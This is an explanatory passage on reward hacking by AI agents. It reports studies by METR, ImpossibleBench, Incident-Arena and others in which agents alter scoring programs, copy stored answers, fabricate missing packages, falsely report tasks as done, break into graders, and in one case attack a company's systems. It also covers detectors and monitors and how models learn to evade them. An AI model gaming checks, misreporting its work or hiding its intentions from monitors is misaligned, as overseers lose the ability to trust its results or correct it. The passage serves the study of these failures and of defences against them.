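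Debate has produced mixed results on the same kind of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who could not read the passage. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, against 60 percent without any help. But in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for both answers, followed by a round of counter-arguments, and reported that people did about as well without them. The studies differ in who wrote the arguments, how long the exchange lasted and what the judges could read, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Debate at least includes an opponent with a reason to expose an invented statistic, and Wen and colleagues'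 raters had no one in that role.

The last option is to leave the judge as she is and correct for what she can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in their two software examples with simulated judges. Ordinary training chose a worse policy in all four settings. A reward model that accounted for the judge's exact beliefs about silent logs led to the best policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck.

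In the fourth setting the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation of CUDA looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the judge's comparisons can't show how much she values each kind of success. A reward model can fit all her choices and still overvalue success with suppressed error messages. More comparisons would not correct this, because she would make the same choices whichever value was right.

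## Language-model agents that pass the check without doing the task

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study approved programs that passed a few simple tests. A language-model agent has more ways to pass a test, because it can run commands, edit files and react to the results, often for hours. The grading program may be on the same computer. If the agent changes that program or finds the stored answers, the program records a success even though the agent hasn't done the task.

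Published figures for how often agents pass the check without doing the task range from under 1 percent of runs to all of them, depending on the task, what the agent can access, and who decides what counts as a case.

### From 0.7 percent to every run

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that got impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had tried the tasks on people and other agents to make sure the instructions were clear. Some agents still altered the scoring program, and others found the answer it would compare theirs with.

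Most of the examples came from o3, an OpenAI model. METR found gaming in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, or about 30 percent of runs, and on one problem it happened in every run. On RE-Bench, agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to get around and may have given them the idea. But the RE-Bench problems may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

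METR's staff made the final decision about each suspicious run. On RE-Bench, they looked for abnormally high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where that search had found gaming. Searching for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, because scores are capped and a gamed run can look like an ordinary success. There, a second model picked out suspicious runs for people to check.

METR compared the two methods on a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three gamed runs and the second model found four, with two in common, for a total of five different runs. If each method misses cases independently of the other, the best estimate of the true number is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, but the true number is higher if both tend to catch the same blatant cases. METR warns that its counts may be far too low.

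Some runs were hard to classify even by hand. On one task, o3 often tried to read the answers from the computer, though they weren't stored there. METR counted these failed attempts as gaming.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of how common gaming is. The same caution applies to later counts. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several of them:

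- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark.
- Cursor, which makes programming tools, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successes the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
- Transluce, a research group, looked at programming sessions with real users for exaggerated claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It rated nearly 2 percent as severe.

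These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts, the second a share of successes and the third a share of sessions. If half of Cursor's 731 runs had succeeded, for example, 63 percent of successes would be about 32 percent of runs. The retrieved solutions presumably worked, which would be enough for somebody who only wanted the software fixed, but they don't show whether the agent could have fixed it on its own.

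### One agent, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and ended up with three very different numbers. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on what METR did with the attempts in which it had caught the model cheating:

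| Treatment of gamed attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It solves three legitimately, fails three and games four. If the gamed attempts count as failures, its success rate is 30 percent, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the tester discards them, the agent has solved three out of six, or 50 percent, and its horizon is exactly 16 hours.

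METR normally counts gamed attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks don't reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours. Discarding the gamed attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

A better scoring rule would not fix this, because a gamed attempt does not show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may underrate the agent, and counting it as a success may overrate it. METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the gaming made METR, an outside tester, more dependent on the developer's own figures.

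OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the review was only meant to check for confidential information, and says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate, so a tester who worded them differently might have found a higher or lower one.

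### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Researchers can measure cheating without judging each run if they build tasks that no agent can pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, does this by making the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a program that adds two numbers, while a test passes only if the program returns 6 for 2 + 3. An agent that follows the instructions fails the test, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

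*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, November 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, cites ImpossibleBench's finding that GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the simple tasks and 66 percent of those in larger codebases.

Matter applied the same idea to agents that install software and get it running. The test projects needed a package the agent could not legitimately get, such as one on a company's private server. The agent could report that the installation was impossible, or make the tests pass by writing a fake package or changing the tests. Matter ran the tests on whatever the agent left behind and counted every pass as fabrication.

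The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs that used Qwen3.5 Plus with SetupX, an existing installation system. This is not strong evidence of misconduct, because programmers often write stand-ins for missing packages during testing, and nothing in SetupX's instructions or the project's documentation forbade it.

Matter then added a rule to the agent's instructions that prohibited writing a replacement and gave reporting the problem as the correct response. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. When the rule was in the project's documentation instead, the agent fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because in many of them it never opened the file.

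Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, ImpossibleBench found that they do, except among Claude models, and Cursor found that they do, except among GPT models. SpecBench, another benchmark of programming agents, found that more capable models game less. One possible reason is that stronger models are better at finding loopholes but need them less, so the result depends on how hard the tasks are.

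### Four judges and the same runs

When a task can be done honestly, someone still has to decide which runs were gamed. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can identify those runs. Ten agents were given faults to repair in working applications, such as a messaging service, producing 3,000 runs on 20 tasks.

An automatic check passed a repair only if the service recovered under continuing traffic. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, leave protected data intact, and stay within the agent's permissions. These conditions ruled out shortcuts such as discarding a backlog of requests instead of processing it.

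Fu and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra read the runs and give each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Runs scoring 0.3 or more counted as attempts, a broad tier that included harmless behaviour such as looking for solution files. Runs scoring 0.85 or more counted as exploits, which typically meant a strategy designed to pass the check instead of making the repair. An exploit that also passed the check counted as a successful exploit.

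Three other models judged the runs too. The table shows their verdicts on the 2,272 runs that all four judges scored:

| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The reported share of runs with suspicious behavior could therefore be 15 percent or 68 percent, depending on which judge is quoted. Much of the disagreement is about the threshold for calling a run suspicious. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put a run in the same category only 51 percent of the time, but they ranked the runs in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85. Fu and colleagues don't claim that any judge is more accurate than the others, and they say they need more human verdicts.

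The judges agree much more closely that clear exploits were rare. The harshest judge found them in 3.2 percent of these runs, so successful exploits made up at most that share by any judge's count. But the count leaves out 728 runs, mainly because at least one judge refused to score them. Claude Opus 5.5 alone refused 696. If models are more likely to refuse runs that look like hacking, the missing runs may include the worst cases.

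In many other runs, the agent left the work undone without gaming anything. It declared the job finished in 756 of the failed runs while the service was still outside its normal limits. Fu and colleagues separately tested whether a false report could get past their automatic check. They altered one task so that the fault returned about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, and the check rejected all 11 reports. Each time, the agent had tried the service and it happened to work just before the fault came back, so the agent was overconfident, not lying. Because the researchers had rigged the task, these 11 runs are evidence about the check, not about how often agents make this mistake.

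In a much clearer case, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 broke into the part of the system that did the grading instead of completing the task. The designers had accidentally left out some of the requirements for submitting work.

### Does the agent know what was wanted?

The program that steered the boat in circles in the lagoon had no concept of a race, so it was enough to say that it did what it was rewarded for and that its designers had chosen the wrong reward. That explanation works less well for a language-model agent that can state the intended goal.

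Just after o3 had produced a plan to game a task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks that it gamed, it reliably answered that its conduct did match the user's intention.

METR also changed the instructions for one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. It counted how often o3's first response included a plan to game the task. Rogero reproduces the results:

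| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is only two runs and could easily be chance, as could the apparent increase to 95 percent. But the table shows that unclear instructions were not the main problem, because o3 usually planned to game the task even when told not to.

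METR paid people more for higher scores on the same tasks, yet it knows of only one person who gamed a task in this way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

Some of Matter's agents wrote down the rule and then broke it. One quoted the ban on replacing missing packages and noted that it should report the problem. It then reasoned that a replacement wasn't really a stand-in, because it was "providing the missing dependency that the project requires", and began to write one. Matter cautions that such notes show what an agent wrote before acting, not necessarily why it acted.

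o3's answers to METR's question have a similar limitation. They show that o3 could recognise the mismatch when asked, but not that it did so when it made the plan.

One explanation that fits these results is that the model habitually repeats tricks that earned reward in training, without aiming at anything. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its gaming there is evidence of what it learned earlier. Habit also fits well with the search for answers that did not exist. It explains why some agents state a rule and then break it, since a model may learn to talk about rules in one kind of training and to pass tests in another.

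Other evidence suggests that models respond to what the grader will accept. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small replication, a model judge found that o3 gamed the same task in 10 of 10 runs. Telling it not to copy the reference solution made no difference. After the experimenter added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 gamed it in only 3 of 10 runs.

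The user's wishes were already clear before that warning. The warning added that a gamed score would be worthless, which should matter to an agent that wants a high score. But it might also have worked by making the situation look less like those in which o3 had learned to cheat. The experimenter checked the judge on only a few examples, and ten runs per version is a small sample.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this more directly in a 2026 study summarised by Rogero. They trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew over o3's original training. Fixed tricks do not easily explain this result, because the model was adjusting to new information about the grader. However, the study is evidence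 about only one model, and a general habit of looking for what the grader accepts could produce the same behaviour.

Rogero also reports several cases in which agents tried other routes after developers blocked the first, which a fixed habit would not explain. In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

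### Clear rules and a way to stop

METR's requests not to cheat had little effect on o3, but more specific instructions have sometimes worked. When ImpossibleBench told GPT-5 to stop and report any test that contradicted its instructions, cheating fell from 92 to 1 percent on simple tasks, but only from 66 to 54 percent on larger ones. Letting the agent ask for human help brought cheating on the larger tasks down to 9 percent.

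Matter built a simple installation agent to compare remedies of this kind. The table shows the number of runs, out of 16, in which each model fabricated the missing package:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16 | 16 |
| A way to report problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against gaming | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and a way to report problems | 16 | 5 |
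| Both, with a rule that named this kind of fabrication | 2 | 0 |
| A direct order to stop and explain if a package was unavailable, with a ban on replacements | 3 | 0 |
| The same order, with a way to report that also ended the run | 0 | 0 |

The general policy did not help on its own, perhaps because it mentioned fake data but not fake packages. Qwen needed a clear way to stop as well as the direct order. With the order alone, it fabricated the package in three runs and ran until the step limit in the other 13. None of the remedies made the models give up too easily, since both always succeeded on a similar project that they could install honestly.

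Sixteen runs without fabrication are encouraging, but an agent that still fabricated 17 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of producing the same result. The remedy's effect also depended on the agent's setup. When Matter added it to SetupX's existing instructions, the agent fabricated the package in 7 of 16 runs, down from 15. The number fell to zero only when reporting a problem became a tool, like the agent's other actions.

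In a second existing system, Repo2Run, even that left 13 of 16 runs with a fabricated package. The system reminded the agent after every step to pass the tests. Matter removed the reminder and replaced the main instructions with ones that put less emphasis on passing, and fabrication fell to zero. Because it made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one stopped the fabrication.

### Hidden tests and other ways to catch gaming

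Another remedy is to keep some tests out of the agent's reach. SpecBench gives agents one set of tests to work with and grades them on a second, hidden set, which checks whether the parts of the program work together. It treats the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of gaming. Honest mistakes also contribute to this difference, because a careful programmer can still overlook a bug that only the hidden tests catch.

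ImpossibleBench found that restricting access to the tests reduced cheating. Hiding the tests entirely also reduced how much legitimate work agents completed, presumably because agents use tests to find their own mistakes.

A detector can look for gaming in the agent's reasoning instead. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the problem. They cut off a model's written reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately and check whether the answer would earn the reward. A model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning first, while one that copies a leaked answer can give it near the start, even if it would have gone on to write a long and plausible solution.

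Suppose a model that does the task honestly has a 0 percent chance of earning the reward after a quarter of its reasoning, 10 percent after half, 30 percent after three-quarters and 100 percent at the end, for an average of 35 percent. A model that copies the answer might have chances of 80, 90, 100 and 100 percent at the same points, for an average of about 93 percent. The method flags a response if its average is higher than was typical for the same model before training.

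Wang and colleagues trained small models on problems with planted loopholes, such as a maths question whose reference number was the answer. They compared their method for detecting gamed responses with a larger model that read the reasoning. Each detector's score combined how many gamed responses it caught with how many of its alarms were correct, and a perfect score was 1. In one maths experiment, their method scored close to 1 and the larger model scored about 0.7. In programming, their method scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

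The method depends on the loophole being easier than the task, so it might miss an agent that works for hours on an elaborate exploit and saves no effort.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a very small model to recognise gaming from records of complete runs. It caught 83 percent of gamed runs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. But when they removed the agent's written reasoning from the records, it caught only 9 percent, and a new version trained without the reasoning caught 23 percent. The detector therefore relies heavily on agents writing down what they are doing. The makers of the records had also told the agents in the gamed runs to look for exploits, so the detector may do worse on agents that game a task unprompted.

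Even with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector can flag more honest runs than gamed ones when gaming is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are gamed, it catches 83 of them but also flags 495 honest runs, so only about one in seven flagged runs was gamed. This is why METR used its own detectors only to choose which runs people should read.

METR warns that penalising a model in training whenever a detector catches it gaming also rewards gaming that the detector misses. OpenAI has found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions while they continue to cheat. METR suggests instead using the detector to find faults in the scoring program and then fixing them. It also finds Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it shows that OpenAI's monitoring can catch such things. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid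 detection.

### Telling the model that gaming is acceptable

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which a model learned to game its training tasks. Rogero reports that the model also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it might have thought the problem was solved.

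The researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that gaming was acceptable. The model could still exploit the loopholes, but learning to do so no longer had the same effect on the rest of its behaviour.

Rogero's explanation is that a model with permission to game a task is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying them. Why the method works is still poorly understood. But the result is hard to explain if training reinforces only the tricks, because they could earn the same reward with or without permission. The model also seems to learn something from whether its behaviour was allowed. It could do so without aiming at reward, so the experiment doesn't settle the question about habits.

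Inoculation prompting has known gaps. Dubiński and colleagues found in a 2026 study that common remedies for this kind of wider misbehaviour can hide it until something in the context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as one safeguard among several. It also does not make the agent complete its task, so developers still have to repair the faulty checks that the gaming exposes.
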